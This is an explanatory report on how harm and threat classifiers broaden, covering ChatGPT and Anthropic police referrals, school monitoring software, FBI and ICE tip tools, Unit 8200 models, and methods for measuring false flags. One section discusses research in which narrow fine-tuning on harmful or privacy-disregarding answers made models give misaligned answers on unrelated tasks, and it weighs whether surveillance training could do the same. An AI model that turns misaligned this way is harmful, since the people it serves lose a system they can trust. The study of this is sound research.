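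The October announcement also widened what ChatGPT will refuse or withhold. All users will get less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers obtained them. OpenAI says the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking" (quoted in Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026), so a historian will get the same answer as someone planning an attack. This is a clear case of ordered broadening, because the rule requires the system to ignore the user's reason for asking, which any good moral judge would consider.

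If a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when information could be misused. It will also be able to end a chat automatically if a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. OpenAI is also restricting practical information about weapons and security systems for users it believes are under 18, even when those users show no violent intent.

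Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the company doesn't define "warning signs". Without a definition, it is almost impossible for outsiders to detect when a classifier has learned too broad a concept. Someone might write about violence repeatedly because they are planning it, writing a novel or recovering from an assault. If ChatGPT ended the novelist's chat, the classifier might have made this mistake, or it might be correctly applying a broad instruction. Outsiders would need to see the instruction to tell which.

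Wider rules don't always produce more flags, either. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August 2026. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, and received no parental alerts. OpenAI had said it would send such alerts only in rare cases of possible acute distress, so a high threshold may explain some of the missing alerts. The system still missed these harms, which is evidence against the idea that it reacts to anything troubling.

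Anthropic reports users to the police too, though there is much less public information about its practice. In October 2026, Wilkins described one case in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*. A woman in Florida allegedly told Claude about a plan to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's monitoring software flagged the chats, an employee read them and judged the threat credible, and the company informed the local police. She faces a felony charge of making a written threat. The sheriff said she admitted using Claude like a diary.

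The alleged plan would fall within even a narrow policy on threats, so the case shows neither kind of broadening. It does raise the question of whether a diary entry can be a threat, since people don't usually expect the person they write about in a diary to read it. A classifier that reads only the words can't answer that question. One case also can't show how often Anthropic makes referrals or how often they are mistaken.

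### Why a good classifier would still be wrong most of the time

People who plan violence are so rare among ChatGPT's users that even a very accurate classifier would mostly flag innocent people. OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. As an illustration, if one user in a million were planning violence, a classifier that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 1,200 people who were planning violence and 1.2 million who were not.

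| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning violence | 1,188 | 12 | 1,200 |
| Everyone else | about 1.2 million | about 1,198.8 million | about 1.2 billion |

In general, if $p$ is the share of users who are planning violence, $r$ the share of them that the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of other users it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

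With these numbers, about one flag in a thousand is correct, a precision of 0.1%. Cutting wrong flags by 90% would still leave about 120,000. If lowering the threshold raised the catch rate to 99.9% and doubled the rate of wrong flags, the system would find about 11 of the 12 missed planners and flag another 1.2 million innocent people.

Human review can improve this enormously, but at five minutes per flagged user, checking 1.2 million flags a week would take 100,000 hours, or about 2,500 full-time reviewers. The reviewers would also have to be extremely accurate. Even if they referred 90% of the real planners and only one in a thousand of the innocent people, they would refer about 1,070 planners and 1,200 innocent people, so more than half of the referrals would be wrong.

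OpenAI's actual numbers must be very different. It made about 200 referrals in three months, or about 15 a week, so either far fewer than one user in a million is planning violence, or OpenAI refers only a small share of those who are. The company also seems to have far fewer than 2,500 people reading violent chats. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to review.

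A company with too few reviewers has a reason to automate more of its responses. It can end a chat automatically, for example, without anyone reading it. Wrongly ending a chat also does far less damage than wrongly reporting someone to the police, so this may be a sensible place to use less human review. But without a reviewer, nobody would notice that the classifier had started flagging the wrong things.

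This arithmetic doesn't depend on learned broadening, because precision doesn't measure what the wrongly flagged people were writing about. OpenAI's staff could learn this by sorting a random sample of dismissed flags by subject, but outsiders don't have such a sample.

OpenAI has published some accuracy figures for a different classifier, the image detector for child sexual abuse material that it released in November 2026 with *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The company estimated that the detector would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The share of flags that are correct should therefore nearly double, since 1 / 0.52 is about 1.9. That could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 40%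 to 77%, so the comparison doesn't show how many flags are wrong. One outside company did give an absolute figure, reporting that its reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material.

A classifier can therefore become narrower without missing more harm, and a company can publish evidence of this without revealing anyone's files. Violent intent is harder to measure than abuse imagery, because reviewers can usually tell whether an image shows abuse but can't know what a user will do later. OpenAI could still publish how many violence flags its reviewers dismiss.

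### Monitoring software in schools

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. Districts sometimes keep their own records of what the software flags, and outsiders can use these records to get a rare look at false alarms.

Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, according to an Associated Press analysis (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). Over 200 of the false alarms, roughly a quarter, came from homework.

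More than a third of the alerts were therefore about something officials thought worth attention, a share hundreds of times higher than in the ChatGPT illustration. This must be partly because Gaggle also looks for more common problems, such as self-harm. Officials may also have counted an alert as useful when it led only to a conversation with an unhappy student.

Subject matter triggered most of the reported mistakes. Gaggle flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also flagged a photography class's pictures for nudity and deleted them, but students who had kept copies showed that it was a false alarm. In Vancouver, Washington, a student got in trouble over a short story with a mildly violent scene, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. About 10% of that district's students were flagged within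 a year, compared with about a quarter at its arts school. Arts students may be more distressed, but they probably also write more stories and essays about distress.

If Gaggle had become a general moral judge, it should also flag students who admit to copying homework, lying to their parents or cheating on a boyfriend, which teenagers often write about. None of the reported cases is like this, so ordinary error explains them better than the idea that Gaggle learned to detect wrongdoing in general. But the evidence is incomplete, because reporters choose striking cases and the published figures for Lawrence don't include the subjects of most dismissed alerts.

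Some of the worst outcomes came from how adults responded to flags that were correct or at least understandable. In Tennessee in 2023, friends teased a 13-year-old girl about her complexion and called her Mexican. She replied in a school chat with a joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her mother, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

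The message did mention mass killing, so flagging it for a person to read is defensible. But a Tennessee law passed that year requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. By requiring this, the legislature broadened the use of such flags, and a system meant to find early warning signs could now lead to jail. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school had not used the product as intended, and wished it had made the incident "a teachable moment". A better classifier might not have prevented this outcome. Staff have little room to treat a message as a joke when the rule covers any threat.

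Lurye also describes a Florida girl who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the comment, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for mental health evaluation, about one for every seven alerts. The figures don't show how many of those children were in danger.

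School officials in Lawrence say that the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If so, two false alarms for every useful alert could be acceptable, provided that a false alarm leads to a short talk with a counsellor. The same error rate would be terrible if each alert went straight to the police, so a school can't decide whether to use a classifier based on its accuracy alone.

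Companies keep their false-alarm rates private, so the public learns them only when a school district keeps its own count. The digital-rights group EFF criticises Gaggle for keeping secret how its AI works while claiming, by its own measures, to have saved 5,790 lives in about five years. Students in Lawrence have sued their district, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1213* records their allegation that Gaggle blocked an emailed request for records. District officials say they have since adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

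### Communities that hand their rules to a language model

Online communities often have volunteer moderators who write their own rules and argue about how to apply them. These volunteers can put the rules into a prompt and have a language model label the posts, which seems to let them keep their rules without doing the tedious work.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that a community loses some control over its own norms when it relies on a model to apply its rules. Their paper is an argument, not an experiment. One reason they give is that models rank the developer's instructions above those of the businesses and people who use the model. A community's rules are near the bottom of this hierarchy and are supposed to take effect only where they don't conflict with the instructions above them.

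A support group for abuse survivors might allow members to describe revenge fantasies. If the developer has told the model to treat such fantasies as dangerous, it may flag the posts anyway. This would look like learned broadening to the moderators, whose policy allows the posts, even though the model was following the developer's instructions. Anyone who investigates such a flag therefore has to check whose policy the model was following.

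In Majumdar and colleagues' Bluesky tests, Llama Guard still partly applied its old rules, which gives this worry some support. But the tests also suggest that communities can reduce wrong flags by writing detailed rules.

Many developers won't start from their own rules. OpenAI's ready-made policies for teenagers cover subjects such as "harmful body ideals" and romantic roleplay. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) notes that OpenAI intended them as a starting point, not a complete definition of safety. But a small company with no policy staff may use them unchanged, and its users would then be subject to OpenAI's idea of a harmful body ideal.

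Neumann and colleagues also worry that volunteers who stop moderating will lose practice in applying the rules to difficult cases. Some volunteers may keep their prompts secret so that members can't evade them, which would make decisions harder to dispute. Neumann and colleagues want AI to assist human moderators instead of replacing them, and members to be able to appeal decisions. That is sensible, but volunteers have their own biases and already struggle with the workload, so a community without AI may also treat its members unfairly.

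The most interesting prediction is that communities may rewrite their rules to suit the model. Suppose the support group gets tired of correcting flags on revenge fantasies and bans the fantasies instead. Those flags would no longer count as out of scope in the group's statistics, so the model would appear more accurate without having changed. The group would have adopted the developer's view of what its members may say.

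## Threat detection in intelligence, policing and border control

Some of the threats that companies detect end up with the FBI, which also takes tips directly from the public. The bureau receives an average of 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day, according to The Washington Times (2024), and uses a machine-learning tool to help decide which ones deserve attention. Other agencies have bought or built tools to judge visa applicants, travellers and people living under military occupation. Outsiders can rarely test these systems, so most of the evidence comes from inventories, contracts, released emails and anonymous sources, which show what agencies asked for much better than they show what the models learned.

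### The FBI's tip score

According to the Department of Justice's 2023 inventory of its AI systems, the FBI's Complaint Lead Value Probability tool reads the text of electronic tips and short written summaries of phone calls, then estimates the probability that each tip has "lead value". A tip has lead value if, for example, it contains a threat to life, or the FBI refers it to another agency or opens a record in Guardian, its threat-tracking system.

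The developers trained the tool on past decisions by complaint reviewers. The score therefore predicts roughly whether a reviewer would act on a tip, not whether the tip describes a threat. The FBI also investigates fraud and corruption, so a high score for a tip about a forged pension claim could be correct and wouldn't be evidence of learned broadening. A more likely problem is that the tool has learned the reviewers' habits. If they followed up weak tips about some groups more readily than others, a model that predicted their decisions accurately would favour the same tips.

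Official accounts differ on how the FBI uses the score. In an undated inventory, the Department of Justice wrote that people review the highest-priority tips first. In FedScoop's *FBI’s AI work includes ‘Shark Tank’-style idea exploration, tip line use case* (2024), FBI official Cynthia Kaiser described a second check, in which language-processing models screen the tips for anything people missed. Social media posts sent to the FBI enter the tip system for review only if they score above a threshold.

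All three accounts could be true of different kinds of tip, but a mistake would do more harm in some uses than in others. A low score in the queue delays a tip that someone will still read, while a low score on a social media post could mean that no reviewer ever reads it. If the FBI later retrained the tool on its reviewers' decisions, the training data would also lack the posts that the old version had wrongly held back.

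Records released to a news site add some detail, though the FBI redacted much of them, including a section on "scores" that may concern accuracy. FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips* quotes a September 2019 email in which an FBI computer specialist wrote that algorithms from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, were "up and running" on the bureau's servers. The specialist warned that two tips in a very small sample "would have been closed in the new workflow", and that more such cases would undoubtedly follow. The email also mentions saving reviewers from "multiple reviews on junk tips". Perhaps one person would still read each tip and a low score would only rule out a second reading, which would fit the FBI's public statements that a human assesses every tip.

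Outsiders can't tell how often the tool misses a real threat because the figures are redacted. At 4,300 tips a day, wrongly closing one in 10,000 would mean about three missed tips a week. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told FedScoop that the public also needs to know that the tool isn't consistently prioritizing tips about certain types of people.

The FBI has since made larger claims for its AI. In May 2026 its director, Kash Patel, wrote that AI now transcribes calls, summarises them and compares them with other complaints, and that every tip receives a lead value. He credited this process with preventing a school shooting in North Carolina, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026). The AI may well have helped, but the case doesn't show that reviewers would have missed the tip or reached it too late without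 it. Patel also wrote that AI had "no role at the Bureau" when he arrived, although the FBI had used the tip score since 2019.

The new summaries could affect the scores. If the tool still processes summaries of calls, as it did in 2023, one model now generates the text that another scores. A caller might say that a neighbour "was going on about the school again". The summary "caller reports neighbour's fixation on school" could score higher than the caller's own words, even though it adds no new information. The FBI hasn't published a test of this.

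The FBI's public reporting has fallen behind its use of AI. The January 2026 inventory listed 50 FBI uses, up from 19 a year earlier, and the bureau had not completed the required risk-management steps for any of its deployed high-impact systems (FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026)). By August the FBI had approved 139 uses. The Justice Department had missed an April deadline for the risk-management work and had not posted an updated inventory (FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026)).

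### How ICE sorts its tips

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a general language model on tips sent through its website since May 2025. The model writes a short summary and recommends a case category so staff can find urgent tips faster. The Department of Homeland Security's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* names Palantir as the vendor and rates the system as not high-impact. Its models had no extra training on agency data.

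ICE's tool therefore can't have learned past ICE reviewers' habits in training, as the FBI's could have. It also can't invent a category, because ICE restricts the tool's recommendations to a fixed list. It could still put a harmless tip in an urgent category, or write a summary more alarming than the original. The summary is always in English, whatever language the tip was in. An analyst who can't read the original has to click a button for a translation, and someone in a hurry may rely on the summary alone.

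The "not high-impact" rating makes sense if an analyst reads each tip before anyone acts on it, but less sense if the category determines which tips analysts have time to read. ICE could settle the question by publishing how often analysts change the recommended category and how long tips in the less urgent categories wait.

### The Extreme Vetting Initiative

Eight years earlier, ICE had wanted software to make a much broader judgment. President Trump's first travel ban, in January 2017, ordered a uniform screening programme for immigrants to assess whether applicants intended to commit crimes or terrorist acts, and how likely each was to become a "positively contributing member of society" and to contribute to the national interest. *The National Vetting Enterprise* (Sharma, 2019) traces how ICE turned this order into a request for machine learning.

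At a July 2017 event for technology companies, ICE said its vetting system must "determine and evaluate" an applicant's probability of becoming a contributing member of society, according to The Intercept's *These Are the Technology Firms Lining Up to Build Trump's Extreme Vetting* (2017). The specification therefore included a broad moral judgment before anyone had trained a model. Software that marked down a law-abiding applicant as a poor contributor to society would have been doing what ICE had asked.

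The existing system, PATRIOT, had a much simpler task. It checked visa applicants against government databases and returned a red light if it found derogatory information and a green light if it didn't. An officer reviewed every result. The new system would also have returned red and green lights, but it would have drawn on social media, blogs, academic websites and other public sources, and kept monitoring people after they entered the country.

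ICE also wanted a minimum number of leads. In a letter that Human Rights Watch (2017) published, a coalition of civil rights groups objected that the programme would use automated decisions to help vet visa applicants and generate leads for deportation. The Register (2017) reported the coalition's complaint that the system had to produce at least 10,000 investigative leads a year, however many people it was appropriate to investigate. If only 500 of the people monitored in a year warranted investigation, at least 9,500 of the 10,000 leads would be wrong, even if the model ranked everyone perfectly.

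In a separate letter, more than 50 technology experts argued that no algorithm could reliably assess the traits ICE wanted to measure, which they called "undefined qualities". They said that trying to predict these traits could lead to arbitrary flags on groups of immigrants "under a veneer of objectivity".

The experts were right about positive contribution to society. A developer needs examples with correct labels, and there is no agreed list of which immigrants contributed positively and which did not. ICE could have substituted something measurable, such as income or arrests, but a model would then have predicted that instead of contribution. Sharma describes another possibility, in which a person tells the model whether each red or green light is correct, but this would have taught the model that person's opinions.

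Terrorist intent is at least a fact about someone, so the objection to predicting it is more practical. Very few visa holders commit attacks, so a model has few examples to learn from and will raise many false alarms, for the same reason as in the ChatGPT illustration. In February 2017 the department's inspector general reviewed four earlier pilot programmes that used social media to screen immigrants. Each had trouble finding derogatory information, producing prioritised leads or even matching accounts to applicants.

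In ICE's defence, the executive order required someone to make these judgments, and human officers had no better definition to work from. Software would at least have applied one standard to everybody. But a single model's consistent answers could hide how vague the standard is, which becomes clear when officers disagree about an applicant.

ICE dropped the machine-learning requirement in May 2018, saying it couldn't find an "out of the box" product that provided the monitoring it wanted. It did not concede that the critics were right. That August, General Dynamics won a $113 million contract to provide 180 analysts, training and management. By then ICE had renamed the programme Visa Lifecycle Vetting, according to IAPP's *ICE drops machine learning extreme vetting tech request*.

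Human Rights Watch's *US Immigration Officials Pull Plug on High-Tech ‘Extreme Vetting’* welcomed the end of automated flagging but noted that people would now apply the executive order's standards by hand. Broader criteria ordered for a classifier can therefore outlast it. Someone who audited only the software in 2018 would have wrongly concluded that the problem was over.

### Threats and criticism in one contract

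In early 2025 ICE sought contractors to monitor the internet for threats against its leaders, staff and buildings, citing an increase in such threats. Protecting staff is an ordinary reason to use a threat classifier. But in the procurement text, ICE also asked contractors to analyze whether posts were positive, neutral or negative, and to count "negative references to ICE" on social media each week. The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You’re Posting Negative Things About It Online* (2025) reported the details.

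Sentiment is a poor guide to threats. These posts are invented, and the last column shows the label a simple sentiment tool would probably assign.

| Post | Threat? | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| "ICE is a disgrace and Congress should abolish it." | No | Negative |
| "So awful that someone shot at an ICE office. Heartbreaking." | No | Negative |
| "Can't wait to surprise that ICE officer at his house tonight!" | Probably | Positive |

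Both negative posts would add to ICE's weekly total, though one writer opposes the agency and the other sympathises with its staff. Both flags would be correct under an instruction to count negative references.

Counting critical posts is less serious than investigating the people who wrote them. Companies routinely count complaints about their products, and a weekly total need not identify anyone. But the contract also called for investigating people whose posts ICE considered suspicious. Contractors were to look for a "proclivity for violence", using psychological profiles and signs such as "empathy" with a group that has violent tendencies, and to supply information such as the person's home address, photograph, employer and possible relatives. The published wording doesn't make clear whether a merely negative post could trigger such an investigation. Critics worry that it could, and the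 contract assigned both tasks to the same contractors.

Cinthya Rodriguez of the immigrant rights group Mijente told The Intercept that ICE had a history of using social media to retaliate against activists. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, warned of a "thought police" scenario, given the administration's threats to punish opponents. Their objections depend more on what ICE might do with the information than on how accurate any classifier is, since a perfectly accurate sentiment tool would make retaliation easier.

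The 2025 document is nearly identical to one ICE published in 2020, which led to a $5.5 million contract with the defence company Barbaricum. The 2025 text is therefore good evidence of a broad policy but not of a change in 2025. To establish when the policy broadened, an investigator would have to find an earlier contract that covered only threats.

Even earlier, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had bought software to detect emotion. It spent about $3.4 million on Fivecast products between 2019 and 2022, according to purchases listed in 404 Media's *The A.I. Surveillance Tool DHS Uses to Detect ‘Sentiment and Emotion’*. The company's documents advertise detection of "risk terms and phrases" and include charts of a person's anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise over time. In one demonstration, a user starts with phrases associated with the far-right Boogaloo movement, such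 as "civil war 2", picks an account that used them, collects all its posts and maps its connections.

CBP said it uses such technology on travellers it believes may threaten public safety, national security, or lawful trade and travel. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, called the tools "junk science". One of Fivecast's charts records peaks of anger and disgust in early 2020, when the pandemic gave many people reasons to be angry, so emotion alone is weak evidence of a threat. Identifying emotion in a post is already difficult, and neither CBP nor Fivecast has published evidence that an intention to hurt someone can be inferred from it.

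ICE has since bought more software of this kind. In September 2025 it paid $2 million for two Penlink products. One of them, Tangles, can analyse the sentiment of a target's posts and add accounts to a watch list (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools*, 2026). ICE also got access to another monitoring platform, Zignal Labs, through a five-year contract worth $5.7 million (Jacobin, *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media*, 2025). By February 2026 the Department of Homeland Security also wanted help from social media sites themselves (The New York Times, *Homeland Security Wants Social Media Sites to Expose Anti-ICE Accounts*, 2026).

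EFF argues that people "you don't like" will eventually use any surveillance tool for purposes you oppose. This claim is too general to prove, but the ICE documents offer some support. The request to count negative references existed under two administrations before it drew this criticism in 2025, and the critics were more alarmed by who was now in charge than by the wording. A policy that covers criticism can cause little trouble for years and then become dangerous without anyone changing the text or the software.

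### Unit 8200's language models

The Israeli army has trained a large language model on Palestinians' intercepted conversations, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a 2025 investigation with Local Call and the Guardian. The model belongs to Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit that specialises in electronic surveillance. Existing models handled formal Arabic but not spoken dialects, and the unit's recordings were a rare source of dialect speech.

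The evidence that the model exists is good. Three Israeli security sources confirmed it, and Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an officer who presented himself as the project's leader, discussed it in a public lecture in 2024. The head of an Israeli AI company also said its employees had worked on the project as reservists. The claim that the training text contained 100 billion words of Arabic comes from a single source. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the reporters couldn't establish whether it had since been deployed.

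This model isn't a harm classifier, and sources expected officers to use it to answer questions about particular people. Much of its training text was everyday talk, such as someone telling a friend to come outside because they were waiting by the school. Learning to predict such talk teaches a model the dialect without labelling anyone as dangerous, so it gives no particular reason to expect learned broadening. Training on these conversations does raise serious privacy concerns, since most of the speakers weren't suspected of anything.

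Smaller models already in use are closer to harm classifiers. Two sources told +972 Magazine that these models help the army identify Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a desire to attack soldiers or settlers. One source described a model that picks out people whose words indicate "troublemaking". The army has also used language models to predict who might throw stones during raids.

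A narrow threat classifier should separate anger at the occupation from a desire to attack soldiers. If the army asked the models to flag both, then the army ordered the broadening. If it asked only for planned attacks and the models also flagged angry people, they may have broadened in training or may just be inaccurate. The sources didn't describe the instructions or the training labels, so we can't tell which happened. "Troublemaking" would be a broad category under any instructions.

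The army didn't answer specific questions but said that any use of technology follows "a rigorous process led by professionals" to make the intelligence as accurate as possible. Several sources considered accuracy the lesser problem. A vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, which lasts six months, can be extended, and requires no charge or trial. One source said that sometimes a division commander "wants 100 arrests per month". Like ICE's 10,000 leads, such a target sets the number of people accused before anyone has looked at the evidence, and a longer list of suspects makes the target easier to meet.

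Language models also raise legal problems for American intelligence agencies, which can collect foreigners' communications without a warrant and pick up some of Americans' messages in the process. Faiza Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that using language models on this material erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties. Those rules limit how agencies may search and use what they have collected, so her concern, like the one about ICE, is how the information is used, even when a model works correctly.

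### Could surveillance training change a model's character?

So far the danger has come from how agencies use models, but some people also worry that the work might affect the models themselves. The question gained attention in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The think tank CNAS (2026) traces the dispute partly to different views about how to handle models' reliability and alignment. In its strategy, published that January, the department had accepted "the risks of imperfect alignment" in order to move quickly.

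The argument applies the persona hypothesis to surveillance. A character that helps track innocent people and collect their secrets probably has little regard for people in general. Training a model to do this work could therefore make it behave badly in unrelated tasks, as training on insecure code did.

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Narrow training on harmful answers can cause broad misbehaviour | Many experiments, with effects that vary by model and data |
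| Training on answers that disregard privacy can do the same | One small experiment, positive for one of two datasets |
| Training on real surveillance tasks can do the same | None |
| The resulting model would misbehave in an agency's other work | None |

The small experiment used a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Researchers trained separate copies on 3,000 questions each, with answers that gave either mildly or strongly bad advice about privacy. They asked the copies open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and counted coherent but misaligned answers that had little to do with privacy. The strong advice raised the share of such answers from 0.25% to 11.25%, while the mild advice left it at 0.25%. Because the two datasets were the same size and covered the same subject, general drift from fine-tuning probably doesn't explain the difference. But the experiment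 had no copy trained on good privacy advice, and another language model scored the answers.

An assistant that gives bad privacy advice misleads its user, whereas one that maps someone's contacts for an analyst does what the analyst asked. This difference could matter a lot, because the misbehaviour caused by training on insecure code disappeared when users in the training examples had explicitly requested that code. An agency could present its training tasks as lawful, supervised investigations, which might then suggest the character of a dutiful analyst. But a model's training data also includes a great deal about secret police and persecuted dissidents, so the framing might not suggest that character if the targets were plainly ordinary people.

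The risk also depends on how the agency builds its system. ICE's tip tool uses commercial models with no extra training on agency data, so the argument doesn't apply to it. An agency could split surveillance into dull tasks, such as translating a message or matching two names, though some tasks, like mapping a person's relationships, would still look like surveillance. Training a model only to label messages would be weaker evidence of bad character than training it to recommend whom to detain. A useful experiment would train two copies of a model on the same surveillance tasks, but describe the targets to one as suspects under a court order and to the other as peaceful critics of the government. If only the second copy misbehaved on unrelated tasks, that would suggest that the purpose of the surveillance matters more than the tasks involved.

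### Judgments made before the analyst reads

A model with no bad character could still distort an agency's conclusions. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within the next couple of years the agency would have AI co-workers that "help draft key judgments" and check drafts against professional standards. In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, a Lawfare article, Graves (2026) argues that this puts AI at the point where information turns into judgment. Before an analyst reads anything, the system may have left out some reports and ranked and summarised the rest.

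Her best example, which involves no AI, is Israeli intelligence's failure to anticipate the Arab attack of October 1973. The agency had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations but discounted them because it assumed that Egypt wouldn't attack without air superiority and that Syria wouldn't attack alone. An AI system that treated certain reports as noise could cause a similar failure, and the analyst might never learn that the reports existed.

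Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, makes a similar case in the CIA's journal. She describes generative AI as a "co-author of analytic reasoning" and worries that it will push analysts towards the most common interpretation. Analysts short of time may accept a fluent draft without much scrutiny, and junior analysts may miss some of the discussions with mentors that teach them to judge evidence.

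The 1973 failure also shows that people do this without AI, so AI should be compared with human analysts, who have their own blind spots. It could reduce the problem by flagging reports that a tired analyst would skip. The greater danger is that many analysts would depend on the same system. If one person habitually reads hostility into ambiguous messages, a colleague may object, but if the software does it, every analyst could start from the same slanted summary.

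Learned broadening would be hard to notice in such a system. People can count the flags from a classifier that flags too much, but a bias against someone's affairs or politics might only lead a model to describe the person as "evasive" or rank an unflattering report near the top, without crossing any threshold. Nobody has shown that intelligence agencies' models do this, but the agencies' usual accuracy tests could easily miss it, because each sentence in a slanted summary can be true.

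Graves wants agencies to treat AI systems somewhat like employees with security clearances. An officer would track what data each system can access and which reports it has influenced, and would recheck the system as its model or task changed. If a system turned out to be unreliable, the agency would have to fix the software, find the judgments the system had helped shape, and decide which to reopen. Pfaff similarly asks for audit logs and for drafts that distinguish the AI's contributions from the analyst's. Without such records, an agency that discovered a slant in its summaries wouldn't know which people it had wrongly come to suspect.

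## Detecting and limiting the spread of a classifier's judgment

An operator can find out whether a classifier flags too much before a wrongly accused person complains, by running it on messages whose correct labels are already known. To show whether a threat classifier also reacts to fraud, the test has to include examples of fraud. Most accuracy tests for a threat classifier contain only clear threats and ordinary harmless text.

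### A test set for scope

The narrow policy from earlier covers only serious threats of physical violence. A test set for it needs five groups of messages. The table gives invented results for two classifiers, with 400 messages in each group.

| Group | Example | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered harm | "Open that gate again and I'll break your arm." | 340 | 340 |
| Wrongs the policy doesn't cover | "I told the insurers my necklace was stolen. It's in my drawer." | 12 | 48 |
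| Breaches of etiquette | "I left her recital early and took the good biscuits with me." | 8 | 12 |
| Harmless text that sounds harmful | "That last hill is going to murder my knees." | 52 | 12 |
| Neutral text | "I told the insurers my necklace was stolen. They sent me a form." | 8 | 8 |

The out-of-scope flag rate is the share of messages in the last four groups that the classifier flags. Each classifier flags 80 of these 1,600 messages, or 5%, and catches 85% of the threats, so the two score the same on the usual measures.

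A second number separates them. Divide the flag rate for uncovered wrongs by the flag rate for neutral text:

$$R = \frac{\text{share of uncovered wrongs flagged}}{\text{share of neutral texts flagged}}$$

This ratio is 1.5 for A (3% over 2%) and 6 for B (12% over 2%). B reacts to wrongdoing, while A mostly reacts to violent words. Each message about a wrong the classifier doesn't cover should be matched with an innocent one among the neutral messages, as in the earlier pair about the necklace.

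A ratio near 1 gives no sign of broadening, but the ratio is unreliable when counts are small. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.6 for A and from 2.9 to 12.5 for B, so only B's result is clearly above 1. Most of the uncertainty comes from the neutral group, where each classifier raised eight flags, so adding neutral messages is the easiest way to improve the estimate. The ratio can also be large when the problem is tiny. For example, a classifier that flags 0.2% of uncovered wrongs and 0.02% of neutral texts has a ratio of 10 but would affect very few people.

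The difference may not show up in ordinary traffic at all. Suppose 95% of the messages the policy doesn't cover are neutral, 3% sound harmful, 1% describe other wrongs and 1% are merely rude. A would wrongly flag 2.34% of these messages and B 2.14%, so an operator who looked only at false alarms in live traffic would choose B.

The correct labels have to come from the written policy, because a platform's past decisions contain mistakes. Majumdar and colleagues had annotators reread Bluesky posts. The annotators marked several moderated posts as safe and found violations in another group of posts that Bluesky's moderation service had left alone. Common sense about harm isn't a reliable guide to the labels either. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tests models on one criterion at a time, and some models blocked requests that merely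 mentioned harmful procedures. Many real platforms might want those requests blocked, but the criterion didn't cover them, so each block counted as a false positive.

### Watching for a rise in wrong flags

A classifier that passes the test in January may fail it in June, after an update to the model or the prompt. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of uncovered wrongs, and the operator wants to notice if that doubles to 4%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of messages needed in each period:

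$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.058}{0.0004} \approx 1{,}140$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.02 and $p_2$ is 0.04. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Detecting a smaller rise, from 2% to 3%, would take about 3,820 messages per period, while detecting a jump from 2% to 8% would take about 200. These figures count only uncovered wrongs, so a mixed test set has to be several times larger.

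The formula assumes a fresh random sample each time, as when staff read a new batch of live messages. A fixed audit set, which the operator scores again after every update, needs fewer messages because most results won't change. If an update adds flags to 2.5% of the set and removes them from 0.5%, about 590 messages are enough. Scores on a fixed set should stay the same every month if nobody has changed the system, apart from any randomness built into the model, so an unexplained change is a reason to look for an undocumented update.

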